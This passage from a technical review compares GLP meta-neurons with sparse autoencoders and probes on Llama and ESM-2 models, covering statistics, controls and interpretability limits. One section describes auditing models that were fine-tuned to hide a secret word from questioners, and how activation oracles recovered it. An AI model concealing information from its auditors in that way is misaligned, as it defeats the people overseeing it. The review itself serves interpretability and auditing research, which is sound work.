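| Annotations, ESM-2 650M (AUC) | 0.932 (0.917–0.946) | 0.872 (0.850–0.893) | 0.850 (0.829–0.871) | 0.872 (0.852–0.891) |
| Properties, ESM-2 8M ($\rho$) | 0.669 (0.617–0.725) | 0.602 (0.557–0.650) | 0.563 (0.525–0.600) | 0.478 (0.413–0.549) |
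| Properties, ESM-2 650M ($\rho$) | 0.555 (0.498–0.613) | 0.569 (0.498–0.648) | 0.373 (0.325–0.420) | 0.373 (0.317–0.424) |

Meta-neurons track annotations better than every alternative on both hosts. The best meta-neuron beats the best SAE feature for 104 of the 110 annotations on the small host and 105 on the large one. It beats MLP neurons for 92 and 109. In Hinjos and Urcelay's annotation-by-annotation comparison, all the differences on the large host have $p < 10^{-17}$. These p-values overstate the certainty somewhat because the annotations aren't independent. For example, five are for the same type of zinc finger, one in general and the others for the first through fourth in a protein. But being better for 105 of 110 annotations would be convincing even if many were near-duplicates.

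Hinjos and Urcelay write that the lead over the SAE is 0.058 on the small host and 0.048 on the large one. The second figure doesn't match their averages, which differ by 0.060. Either way, the lead is about the same on both hosts, although the large host has about 80 times as many parameters.

The ranking of the other methods varies more between models. The host's own MLP neurons beat the SAE in the small model, as they do in Llama, but come last in the large one. They therefore don't seem to beat SAEs in transformers generally. Their rank may depend on the layer, which is the fourth of 6 in the small model and the eighteenth of 33 in the large one.

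Results also vary widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. On the large host, a meta-neuron identifies the most common kind of zinc finger with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.758 for the best SAE feature. For protein kinases, a large family of enzymes, the meta-neuron scores 0.993 and the SAE feature 0.786. But a single coordinate of the residual stream reaches 0.984 for kinases, so the gap comes more from the SAE's poor performance than from any special ability of the GLP. For a domain called the SOCS box, the SAE feature is slightly better, at 0.987 compared with 0.972.

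No kind of unit does well on secondary structure, the local shape of the protein chain. The best meta-neuron for helices has an AUC of 0.782 on the small host and 0.644 on the large one. For turns, the best AUC is about 0.60 on both, not far above guessing. The SAE features do worse. A GLP can therefore have the best average and still lack a good unit for some concepts, including basic ones.

This protocol differs from the Llama protocol in two ways. Hinjos and Urcelay record the meta-neurons at three noise levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and choose among all of them. On the small host this gives $3 \times 30{,}720 = 92{,}160$ candidates before the shortlist, compared with 10,240 SAE features. They also report only AUC for the annotations. InterPLM, the project that released the SAEs, relies mainly on a version of the F1 score, which depends on a threshold for counting a feature as active. Hinjos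 and Urcelay say they can't rule out a different ranking under that measure.

### Why continuous properties are different

On the small host, the GLP's lead over the SAE extends to continuous properties, with the meta-neuron better on eight of the ten. On the large host, the SAE is slightly ahead on average. The meta-neuron is better on four properties, the SAE feature is better on five, and the two are equal to three decimal places on one. The SAE's lead comes from a single property, on which it scores 0.799 and the GLP scores 0.610. Without that property, the GLP would be ahead by about 0.005.

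The GLP for the large host was trained on only a fifth as many activations, which could be part of the reason. But it can't be the whole reason, because the other three methods also score lower on the large host, and none of them uses a GLP. The large host's GLP also does very well on annotations.

The theory of denoising offers another possible reason. Threshold detectors help a denoiser with rare features, and most of the annotations are rare. A protein's charge is a sum of small contributions from many amino acids, and removing noise from one amino acid's activation doesn't require a unit whose average over the whole protein tracks that sum. This would explain the lead on annotations, but it makes the lead on continuous properties at 8M more surprising.

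### Training compute and the noise level

Luo and colleagues report that probe scores rise with training compute. They measured the four GLPs for Llama1B at many points during training, this time with $t = 0.5$ and only one candidate unit per block. The average AUC rises smoothly as the diffusion loss falls. None of the curves levels off, so they expect more compute to raise the scores further, although the curves must flatten eventually because the AUC can't exceed 1.

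Some of the increase may come from how the units are chosen. The method is to "anchor at the last checkpoint", which seems to mean picking the candidates from the fully trained network and measuring the same units at earlier stages. If so, the earlier scores may be too low, because a half-trained GLP may have had a better unit elsewhere. Comparing only the finished models avoids this problem, but the larger models have more candidates. With one candidate per block, the smallest model has 3 for each task and the largest has 24, and the best of 24 tends to score higher than the best of 3 even if the larger model's units are no better on average. Choosing new units at every checkpoint, from the same number of candidates for each model, would show how much of the trend remains. Some of it probably would, since dense probes, which don't require picking a unit, also improve with compute.

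The trend is cleaner at $t = 0.5$ than at the $t = 0.1$ of the main comparison, probably because heavier noise forces the GLP to infer more of the activation, as Luo and colleagues suggest. The formula that gives half a bit per coordinate at $t = 0.5$ supports this explanation, since it gives up to 3.2 bits at $t = 0.1$. With so much of the activation intact, even a poorly trained GLP can have units that separate the classes, because each unit combines many coordinates of a nearly clean activation. At $t = 0.5$, a unit has to pick out the concept from an input that is half noise, so a better model of the activations helps more.

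A nearly clean input makes sense for the same reason if the goal is to get the best detector. Luo and colleagues treat $t$ as a setting to tune, so they presumably used 0.1 because it gave higher scores. But the two main claims about meta-neurons then rest on different noise levels. The comparison with SAEs is at low noise, where training makes a less consistent difference, and the clearest evidence that training improves the units is at a noise level they didn't use for that comparison. A comparison with SAEs at $t = 0.5$ would also be useful, even if the GLP's lead were smaller.

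### Where the best units are

For each of the 113 tasks, Luo and colleagues also recorded which block of the Llama8B GLP contained the best meta-neuron. It was most often in the middle of the network. As in the image diffusion models described earlier, the last blocks are probably too close to the output, and the first ones come before much processing has happened. This GLP has only six blocks, so "the middle" is imprecise, and the pattern may differ in the GLPs with 24.

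The best unit for baseball, with an AUC of 0.99, is in the first block. A unit there depends on the noisy activation through just two dot products, so Llama8B must already represent baseball in a form almost as simple as a direction. SAEs assume that concepts take this form, and finding it doesn't require a deep denoising network. The best unit for whether one sentence contradicts another is in the fifth block and has an AUC of only 0.74. Contradiction is a relation between two statements, so detecting it may well take more processing, and the GLP's depth would be more useful there. Two examples can't establish this pattern, but an easy test would be to compare, for each task, the best unit in the first block with the best one in the middle.

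### Other host models

There seem to be no published replications on other host models yet. Two other groups have trained flow-matching models on language-model activations and could in principle run the same test. *Context--Answer Metamodels* covers Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but it applies probes to the predicted activations, not to the hidden units of the network that predicts them. The units of UniSteer, Shi and colleagues' model, would not be directly comparable because they also depend on a text description.

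The evidence comes from only four hosts and two research groups. The agreement between the groups is still important evidence, because Hinjos and Urcelay found the same advantage for yes-or-no concepts while working with amino acids instead of text, using SAEs from a different source and applying a stricter rule for negative examples. But both groups used nearly the same GLP design, so it isn't known whether the result depends on the gated MLP blocks, the width or the prediction of velocity. Large current language models are also untested, since the biggest host so far has 8 billion parameters.

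## Is the advantage new information, concentration, or an effect of the test?

A GLP's best units could beat an SAE's because the GLP makes more information available, because it gathers the same information into fewer units, or because the test suits it. The published results are good evidence against new information and fairly good evidence for concentration. The advantage could still be an effect of the test, mainly because neither group has reported scores for an untrained denoiser.

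### What all the units contain together

A GLP computes its meta-neurons from an activation and random noise, so strictly speaking they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation doesn't. But a GLP could make that information easier to use. A linear probe on the activation will miss a concept that only a complicated function of the activation reveals, but a deep network might convert the information into a form that a linear probe can detect.

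Luo and colleagues checked this by fitting dense probes, which use every unit at once, on the same 113 tasks. The last column of the table shows the best single unit's AUC, reported earlier, as a fraction of the dense probe's AUC, after subtracting 0.5 (the score for guessing) from both.

| Host model | Kind of unit | AUC with all units | 95% interval | Share reached by the best single unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
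| Llama1B | Layer output | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 | 64% |
| Llama1B | MLP neuron | 0.93 | 0.91–0.94 | 67% |
| Llama1B | SAE feature | 0.85 | 0.82–0.87 | 57% |
| Llama1B | Meta-neuron | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 | 81% |
| Llama8B | Layer output | 0.94 | 0.93–0.96 | 61% |
| Llama8B | MLP neuron | 0.94 | 0.93–0.96 | 73% |
| Llama8B | SAE feature | 0.90 | 0.88–0.92 | 65% |
| Llama8B | Meta-neuron | 0.94 | 0.92–0.96 | 84% |

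A linear probe on all of the GLP's units only matches one on the raw layer output, so the GLP doesn't make these concepts more readable to a linear probe overall. It does concentrate the information more in individual units. A probe on one meta-neuron gets more than 80% of the way from guessing to the dense score, while a probe on one coordinate of the layer output gets just over 60%.

The SAE scores lower even with all its features, so it has lost some of the information. A likely cause is that its few active features leave out part of the activation, as its reconstruction error also shows. The total number of features isn't the cause, because the GLP for Llama1B has many more units and loses nothing. The SAE's loss may explain a good part of the GLP's lead. The gap between the two methods is 0.14 with single units and still 0.07 with all units on Llama1B, and 0.11 and 0.04 on Llama8B. A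 GLP therefore provides information that an SAE loses, but the raw activation already contained it.

Luo and colleagues argue that dense probes leave activation models little room for improvement on these tasks, and that 1-D probes are more informative because they show larger differences between the methods. That is reasonable for finding out which method localises concepts. But someone who only needs a detector gains nothing from the GLP, because a logistic regression on the raw activation does equally well.

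### How SAEs do against ordinary probes

The tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAE features help people build better probes and reached a similar conclusion about SAEs. The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The competing methods applied logistic regression, regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network to the raw activation.

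To compare SAE probes with other methods, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing among them. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing on validation data avoids the mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

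Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might prevent overfitting. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings, although the procedure sometimes chose them for as many as 40 tasks. The probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other purposes, and no published reply seems to dispute their results.

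Beating an SAE on these tasks is thus a modest achievement. Nobody seems to have run the same practical test with a GLP. Its dense score equals that of the raw activation, so it probably wouldn't help when labels are plentiful. A single good unit is hard to find when labels are scarce, which is when it might seem more useful. With five positive and five negative examples, a unit unrelated to the concept has a 2/252 (0.8%) chance of separating them perfectly, so about 1,560 of the 196,608 meta-neurons for Llama1B would do so by luck.

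Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes the same problem for SAEs and applies a statistical filter to 512 features of a very small language model. Only 129 passed as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The GLP studies test the chosen unit on new examples, so they avoid reporting lucky matches as successes, but this doesn't make the right unit easier to find with few labels.

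### Can SAE features reproduce the winning meta-neurons?

Hinjos and Urcelay tested the concentration hypothesis directly in their protein models. For each annotation where the best meta-neuron had beaten the best SAE feature (104 on the small host and 105 on the large one), they ran two tests on that meta-neuron.

One test was a linear regression that predicted the meta-neuron's value from all 10,240 SAE features. It was scored by $R^2$, the share of the value's variance it explained on new data. The other was a joint probe, a logistic regression on the 2, 5, 10 or 20 SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes. Hinjos and Urcelay recorded the smallest number of features with which the probe reached the meta-neuron's test AUC.

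| Result | ESM-2 8M | ESM-2 650M |
|---|---|---|
| Median $R^2$ (middle half of the values) | 0.76 (0.71–0.84) | 0.73 (0.63–0.80) |
| Annotations needing 2 SAE features | 7 | 14 |
| Annotations needing 5 | 23 | 43 |
| Annotations needing 10 | 36 | 32 |
| Annotations needing 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Annotations where 20 aren't enough | 10 | 4 |

A joint probe therefore matches the meta-neuron for 94 of 104 annotations on the small host and 101 of 105 on the large one. Matching a typical meta-neuron takes 6 to 10 SAE features on the small host and 3 to 5 on the large one. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the SAE has the same information but spreads it over several features, and the joint probe results support this well.

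When 20 features aren't enough, the shortfall is usually small, with a median of about 0.004 AUC. The largest, 0.171, is on the small host, for amino acids that act as proton acceptors in the active site of an enzyme. The meta-neuron's AUC there is 0.803, so the joint probe must have scored about 0.63, although the best single SAE feature had reached 0.715. Adding that feature to the joint probe would probably have halved the shortfall, so much of it seems to come from ranking features by the difference in averages, not from information missing from the dictionary. On the large host, the largest shortfall is 0.054, for a different annotation.

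The regression is harder to interpret. The small host's activations have 320 numbers and the SAE has 32 times as many features, so a weighted sum of those features can approximate a wide range of functions. An $R^2$ of 0.76 would be more impressive if meta-neurons that track no annotation had much lower values, but Hinjos and Urcelay don't report values for such meta-neurons.

The unexplained quarter of the variance could have several sources. A meta-neuron is a product of two terms, which a sum of SAE features can only approximate. It may also contain random noise, because the search includes noisy inputs. If Hinjos and Urcelay add fresh noise before reading the meta-neurons, as Luo and colleagues do, no set of SAE features could predict the variance caused by that noise. Only the remaining variance could reflect content that the SAE lacks, and that content may be unrelated to the annotation.

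Two annotations on the small host show that $R^2$ is a poor guide to this. For the SH2 domain, a part of many signalling proteins, the SAE explains just 17% of the meta-neuron's variance, but ten SAE features detect the domain as well as the meta-neuron does. For disulfide bonds, the SAE explains 96% of the variance, and 20 features still don't quite reach the meta-neuron's AUC of 0.997. The joint probe is a better guide because it measures information about the annotation itself.

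Hinjos and Urcelay compare up to 20 SAE features with only one meta-neuron, so they show that the SAE contains the information in that unit, but not whether it contains all the information in the whole GLP. Twenty meta-neurons might clearly beat twenty SAE features. The dense probes on Llama suggest that they would, since the SAE performs worse there even with its full dictionary.

### How AUC treats sparse features

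An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, and this affects its AUC. Take a unit that is either on or off. Let $h$ be its hit rate, the share of positive examples on which it is on, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the same share for negative examples. In a random pair of one positive and one negative example, the positive one ranks higher with probability $h(1-f)$. The two tie with probability $hf + (1-h)(1-f)$, and a tie counts half, so

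$$\mathrm{AUC} = h(1-f) + \tfrac12\big[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac12\,(1 + h - f).$$

A feature that is active on 60% of positives and 1% of negatives has an AUC of only 0.795. If both classes are equally common, 98% of the inputs that activate it are positives. Most people would call this a good feature, but the positives it misses lower its AUC by 0.2. Real SAE features vary in strength, which can break ties when both the positive and the negative in a pair activate the feature. That happens in only 0.6% of pairs here, so it can't change the AUC by more than 0.003.

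Two features can also have the same AUC even if one has many more false positives. The average for SAE features on Llama1B is 0.70. A feature would get that score if it were on for 40% of positives and no negatives, or if it were on for 70% of positives and 30% of negatives. The first would be far more useful to someone who wants to know what an active feature means.

Other measures can reverse the order in which AUC ranks two units. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. If a concept is present in 5% of examples, the feature above has a precision of 76% and an F1 of 0.67. A unit that is never exactly zero and has an AUC of 0.85 reaches an F1 of only 0.36, even with the best threshold, if its values follow a normal distribution of the same width in each class. Hinjos and Urcelay's caveat that the ranking might differ under F1 is therefore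 serious, particularly because most of their annotations are rare.

The misses can also come from a real defect in the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate an SAE feature, and counted how many of the new texts activated it too. They sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B and could evaluate 2,061. Of the 1,347 that seemed clearly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged most of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its usual examples, so flaws in the generated texts don't explain most of the misses. Absorption is one known cause of these misses. Features in wider SAEs also activated on a smaller share of the new texts on average.

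Still, most features in this sample did well, and only about 6% of the interpretable ones failed to activate on half or more of the text they stand for. If SAE features usually activate on what they stand for, a low hit rate in a probing test may often mean that the feature stands for something narrower than the label. A feature for pitchers, for example, would be inactive on most baseball players. This is only a guess, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly 80% of the features they sampled, including many rare ones.

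AUC thus probably exaggerates the GLP's lead for people who need to trust a feature when it is active, but the lead is real for people who need a unit that covers a whole concept. Hit rates and false-alarm rates for the top-scoring units would show how much of the lead comes from misses, and both research groups could compute these rates from the values they already have.

### Were the SAEs fair opponents?

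Neither group trained its own SAEs. Luo and colleagues used public ones made by Chanin for Llama1B and by the Llama Scope project for Llama8B, and Hinjos and Urcelay used those from InterPLM. This has the advantage that nobody could have weakened the baseline on purpose, but it leaves several inequalities:

- **Size.** Going by the dimensions of the SAEs, the GLP for Llama8B has more than three times as many parameters as its SAE, and the one for Llama1B about 49 times as many. (Luo and colleagues round that SAE's 67 million parameters up to 0.1 billion, which would give a ratio of 33.) For the protein models, the ratios are about 12 on the small host and 49 on the large one.
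- **Tuning.** Luo and colleagues chose the noise level $t$ as a hyperparameter, but tested only one SAE per host. The closest equivalent for an SAE is the number of active features, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more of them gave better probes. The width of the dictionary made little difference.
- **Choice of units.** The protein study lets the GLP use its best unit from three noise levels. The SAE gets a single reading.
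- **Position.** The Llama study reads only the last token of each text. A feature that is active on the word "baseball" itself may be inactive by the end of the sentence, while a unit that is rarely zero may still carry a trace of it.

The protein results help with the last point, because Hinjos and Urcelay test every amino acid at its own position and the SAE still loses on nearly all annotations. Reading other positions might not help SAEs on text either. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE features from several tokens looked promising at first, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

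The GLP's lead over SAEs isn't explained by a larger number of units. Luo and colleagues find no relationship between the number of units and the scores, and on Llama8B the GLP outscores the SAE with fewer units. The number of units could still matter within one method. If one could search only 2,000 of a GLP's 196,608 meta-neurons, the best one found would almost certainly score lower.

A fairer test would use an SAE trained on the same activations, with a similar number of parameters and a tuned number of active features. This would probably narrow the gap, but it is unclear by how much, because larger dictionaries also have more feature absorption and splitting, which lower the hit rate of any single feature.

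### Would an untrained denoiser do as well?

Neither study reports 1-D probe scores for a GLP with random weights, which would have the same number of units and the same nonlinearities as a trained one but would have learned nothing about activations. If its best units tracked concepts almost as well as a trained GLP's, the advantage would come from searching many random combinations of an informative vector's entries, and the theory of denoising would explain little of it.

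A rough calculation suggests that this is plausible. The coordinates of the residual stream are close to arbitrary directions, and on Llama1B the best of 2,048 has an average AUC of 0.77. Suppose that, along any direction, the two classes have normal distributions of equal width, and that the distance between their means, in standard deviations, varies normally across random directions. The best of 196,608 random directions should then reach an AUC of about 0.83, almost as high as the trained GLP's 0.84. On Llama8B, the same calculation for 98,304 directions gives about 0.81, well below the GLP's 0.87.

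These estimates ignore differences between tasks, and an untrained meta-neuron is a product of two directions, which may be a worse detector than a single direction. Even so, they show that the Llama1B comparison is inconclusive without the control, and that the Llama8B comparison is better evidence for an effect of training.

Probe scores rise during training, which is further evidence that training matters. But they rise less consistently at $t = 0.1$, the noise level used in the comparison with SAEs. A random network is also most likely to do well at that level, because it would lose little of the information in such a clean input.

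Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran such a control for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for the trained models, and language models could explain their features about as well. Since the random models hadn't been trained, the features can't have reflected anything learned. They may have reflected the input text instead, because even a random transformer gives different words different activations.

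Probing is better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. On Pythia-1B, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports much higher probing scores for SAEs on the trained model than for SAEs on a random one. Linear probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. Still, the 84% means that the words of a text are enough to answer many probing questions. A GLP trained on a random model's activations would show how many of its meta-neurons respond to word choice alone.

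Heap and colleagues randomised the host model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead, which is closer to the control that GLPs lack. They froze the decoder's directions at random values, or froze the encoder's, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only slightly, and trained everything else as usual. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the restricted SAEs came close to normal ones:

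| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the host's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The mildest restriction isn't very strict, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that start. Even so, a difference of 0.03 in probing is small for a test meant to show whether an SAE has learned the right features.

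Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, most of them rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Both SAEs in Luo and colleagues' Llama comparison are TopK, so the comparison at least used the type that did best on this test.

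If partly random SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones, beating a trained SAE is weak evidence that a method has found the host's own features. An untrained GLP would then be the most informative missing baseline.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several experiments would give different results depending on where the GLP's advantage over SAEs comes from.

| Experiment | New information | Concentration | Effect of the test |
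|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the part of a winning meta-neuron that SAE features can't predict | It still detects the concept | It is close to guessing | It is close to guessing |
| Compare the best 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 units of each kind | The GLP stays ahead | The lead shrinks as units are added | Depends on the cause |
| Run the same search on an untrained GLP | Much lower scores | Much lower scores | Similar scores |
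| Search equally many units of each kind and also report F1 | The GLP stays ahead | The GLP stays ahead | The lead shrinks or reverses |

The untrained GLP takes the least compute of these because it needs no training. Anyone could use the released code to build the network with random weights and repeat the search on the same 113 tasks. The comparison should cover both $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$ and include an equal number of random directions. If the untrained network scored below the host's MLP neurons on both hosts, that would be strong evidence that denoising itself concentrates concepts into single units.

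## Can the units be used to explain a network?

Meta-neurons are good detectors of concepts that someone has already listed, but explaining a network takes more than detection. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a three-step cycle in which researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour, for example by changing the part. Researchers can apply all three steps to SAE features, with known errors at each. With meta-neurons, they have so far only briefly explored the second step, proposing what each unit does.

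### Finding and naming concepts

Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept, so a researcher looking for concepts nobody has listed has to start from a unit and work out what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues did this for SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and found, among others, features for deception and sycophancy. They caution that such a feature proves little by itself, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

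Luo and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on the meta-neurons that scored highest in their probing tests. They took a million tokens from 16,000 web documents and found the three documents on which each unit was most active. For the baseball unit, which had a probe AUC of 0.99, these were about a Major League player, a winning run crossing home plate, and a commissioner's policy on steroids. For the contradiction unit, which had an AUC of 0.74, they were about the lessons of the Vietnam War, the diamond industry in the city of Surat, and the colour yellow.

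Luo and colleagues describe the second group as expressions of disagreement, but only the Vietnam passage expresses disagreement. The other two draw a contrast, and all three contain the word "but". A unit that responds to words of contrast would fit the examples at least as well, and might also reach an AUC of 0.74.

Three examples are too few to settle such questions. If only half of the texts that strongly activate a unit fit its name, three random ones will all fit with a probability of $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$. At the usual 5% level, three matches rule out only shares below 37%. The three strongest examples also probably fit the name better than three random ones would. They show only positive activations, although a unit can take both signs, and the published examples cover just two of 98,304 meta-neurons. In both cases the probe had already supplied the name, so the examples only check whether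 it fits.

Researchers label SAE features on a much larger scale, using two language models. One reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. The other uses only that description to predict whether the feature is active on new texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score. Tian and colleagues trace the method to work by Bills and colleagues (2023) on ordinary neurons.

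Feature descriptions often score highly, but the scores are a weak test. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Descriptions also tend to be too general. Tian and colleagues had a language model write texts based on a feature's examples, and the texts were less likely to activate the feature when the model was also given its description. Description scores correlate only weakly (0.24) with how reliably a feature activates on texts like its examples.

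Label scores can also change when a feature's usefulness doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that handle the activations' largest principal component separately. Handling this component separately raised label scores for the most important features on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but lowered them on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy of probes on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

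A description of what activates a feature may not describe its effect on the host's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that gives a feature two labels, one based on the texts that activate it and one based on how the output changes when the feature is edited. Among features for which both labels were reliable, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%.

Hinjos and Urcelay list automated labelling of meta-neurons as future work, and no one seems to have published an attempt. The standard method would need changes because it contrasts texts on which a feature is active with texts on which it is zero, and a meta-neuron is almost never exactly zero. The method would also have to treat large positive and large negative values separately and use a fixed noise level.

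Interpreting the activations on a single token would also be harder. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token on average, while the largest GLP gives 196,608 values. Keeping only the meta-neurons more than three standard deviations from their average would still leave about 530 on an ordinary token, if the values followed normal distributions.

### Splitting an activation into parts

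An SAE splits an activation into feature directions and a measurable remainder. A meta-neuron has no direction of its own in the host's activation space, but it has an output vector inside the GLP. Its block multiplies this vector by the meta-neuron's value and adds the result to the GLP's running vector. If the GLP's final step is linear, the predicted velocity is the sum of these contributions and a transformed copy of the input. This sum has many terms, few of them zero, and it gives a velocity, which includes the noise, instead of an activation.

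The sum also omits a unit's influence on later blocks. Suppose unit A has the value $a$ and adds $a$ to the output. Unit B, in a later block, has $a$ as its gate input and a second dot product of 1, and the network subtracts B's value from the output. The output is then $a - \mathrm{SiLU}(a)$. At $a = 2$, A contributes 2 directly, but switching it off would change the output by only 0.24. At $a = -2$, switching it off would change the output by 1.76, so no fixed direction describes A's effect, even with only two units.

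### Changing a unit and tracing its effects

To test whether the host uses an SAE feature, a researcher can set its strength to a chosen value $c$ and see how the host responds. Hinjos and Urcelay do this for protein features and add the remainder back so that the edit doesn't lose it. Let $z$ be the list of feature strengths, $z'$ the same list with feature $k$ set to $c$, and $d_k$ the direction of that feature. Because the decoder is linear, everything except feature $k$ cancels:

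$$\tilde h = \mathrm{Dec}(z') + \big(h - \mathrm{Dec}(z)\big) = h + (c - z_k)\, d_k.$$

In the opening baseball example, changing the baseball feature from 2 to 0 turns $(1.28,\ 1.54,\ 3.00)$ into $(0.08,\ -0.06,\ 3.00)$ and leaves the past tense intact.

The best detector of a concept isn't necessarily a good way to control it. Hinjos and Urcelay chose the SAE feature that best identified zinc fingers, with an F1 of 0.907, but no value they set it to produced a complete zinc finger. They attribute this partly to the edit, which treats each position separately and can't coordinate distant amino acids. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with meta-neurons, because the only evidence for them so far is that they detect concepts.

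Tracing a chain of features through the host is harder than changing a single feature. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that SAEs describe activations, not what an MLP does to them. A link between features on either side of an MLP therefore passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, and researchers have to estimate it separately for each input. Transcoders, which imitate the MLP, are meant to help. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which features for the player and for sport combine into a feature for discussion of basketball.

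A meta-neuron can't be part of such a chain, because the host never takes it as input. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest holding a meta-neuron at a target value while the GLP removes noise, so that the finished activation reflects the change. There seems to be no published test of this. A test would need a control, because adding and removing noise changes an activation even when no unit is held fixed. One could denoise the same noisy activation twice, once with the unit held fixed and once without, then insert each result into the host separately and compare the outputs.

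Units in the first block allow a simpler test. Apart from any rescaling of the input, the baseball unit depends on just two directions of the activation. Removing both from Llama8B's activations and then asking Llama8B about baseball players would show whether it relies on what the unit detects. The result could be compared with the effect of removing an SAE's baseball direction.

### Is the denoiser itself in need of explanation?

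A GLP is itself a deep network, so using one to explain another network may only replace one network that needs explaining with another. The GLP for the larger protein model has 1.28 billion parameters, about twice as many as the protein model itself. To find out what a unit in one of the GLP's middle blocks computes, a researcher would have to interpret the GLP, perhaps by training an SAE on its hidden layers, as Kim and colleagues did for image generators. An SAE is easier to inspect because each feature's relation to the activation is visible in one encoder vector and one decoder vector, though someone still has to work out what the feature means.

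The usual reply is that an opaque tool can still be useful as long as its results can be checked. This is convincing when the result is a detector. Researchers can use labelled examples to test whether a meta-neuron finds kinases in new proteins, and they don't need to know how it does so.

The reply is weaker when the result is a claim about the host. A deep unit might combine several facts from the activation to compute something that the host never computes. This risk seems small on average for the 113 tasks in the Llama study, because a linear probe on the raw activation does as well as one on all the meta-neurons. We would not have this evidence for a concept that only a deep meta-neuron detects.

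SAE features could make meta-neurons easier to interpret. On the protein models, a weighted sum of SAE features explains about three quarters of the variance of a typical winning meta-neuron. If a sum of only a few features explained nearly as much, their labels would give a readable description of the meta-neuron, and the unexplained variance would measure how much the description misses. But any description built this way would have the same flaws as the labels.

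### Describing activations in words

Another group of methods accepts an opaque network in return for answers in plain language. In LatentQA, introduced by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), a language model learns to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles extend this to arbitrary questions. In a post about them, Anthropic describes the procedure:

1. Record activations from the model under study.
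2. Write a prompt for the oracle, usually a copy of that model, with one placeholder token per activation and a question.
3. Add each activation to the oracle's own residual stream at its placeholder, in layer 1.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The oracle learns by answering questions about the hidden instructions given to the model, answering yes-or-no questions about the text, and predicting the text before or after the recorded token. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can supply large amounts of data.

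Anthropic tested oracles on four auditing tasks from 2025, each using a model fine-tuned to hide something. In one, the model gives hints about a secret word but never names it. The researchers gave the oracle the activation at the marker for the assistant's turn and asked it for the word. On three tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, although they had never been trained on activations from the fine-tuned models. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could already get the model to reveal its secret.

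This is closer to finding unknown concepts than anything meta-neurons have done, because nobody gave the oracle a list that contained the secret. But someone still had to know there was a secret to ask about. Anthropic notes that an oracle doesn't describe everything in an activation, whereas an SAE can in principle reveal a meaning nobody thought to look for.

Oracles also add their own conclusions, and the problem is more serious for them than for GLPs. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, which the oracle infers itself. At worst, an oracle makes up a plausible answer. A GLP can't do this, but it also can't answer questions. Luo and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, since oracles put activations into words and GLPs model their distribution.

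### What each method costs

Reading an activation with a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. An SAE needs only its encoder for this, which has half of its parameters. The table compares these estimates with the number of operations needed to run the host up to the layer being read.

| Host model | Network | Parameters used (billions) | Operations per activation (billions) |
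|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1B | Host, up to the middle layer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
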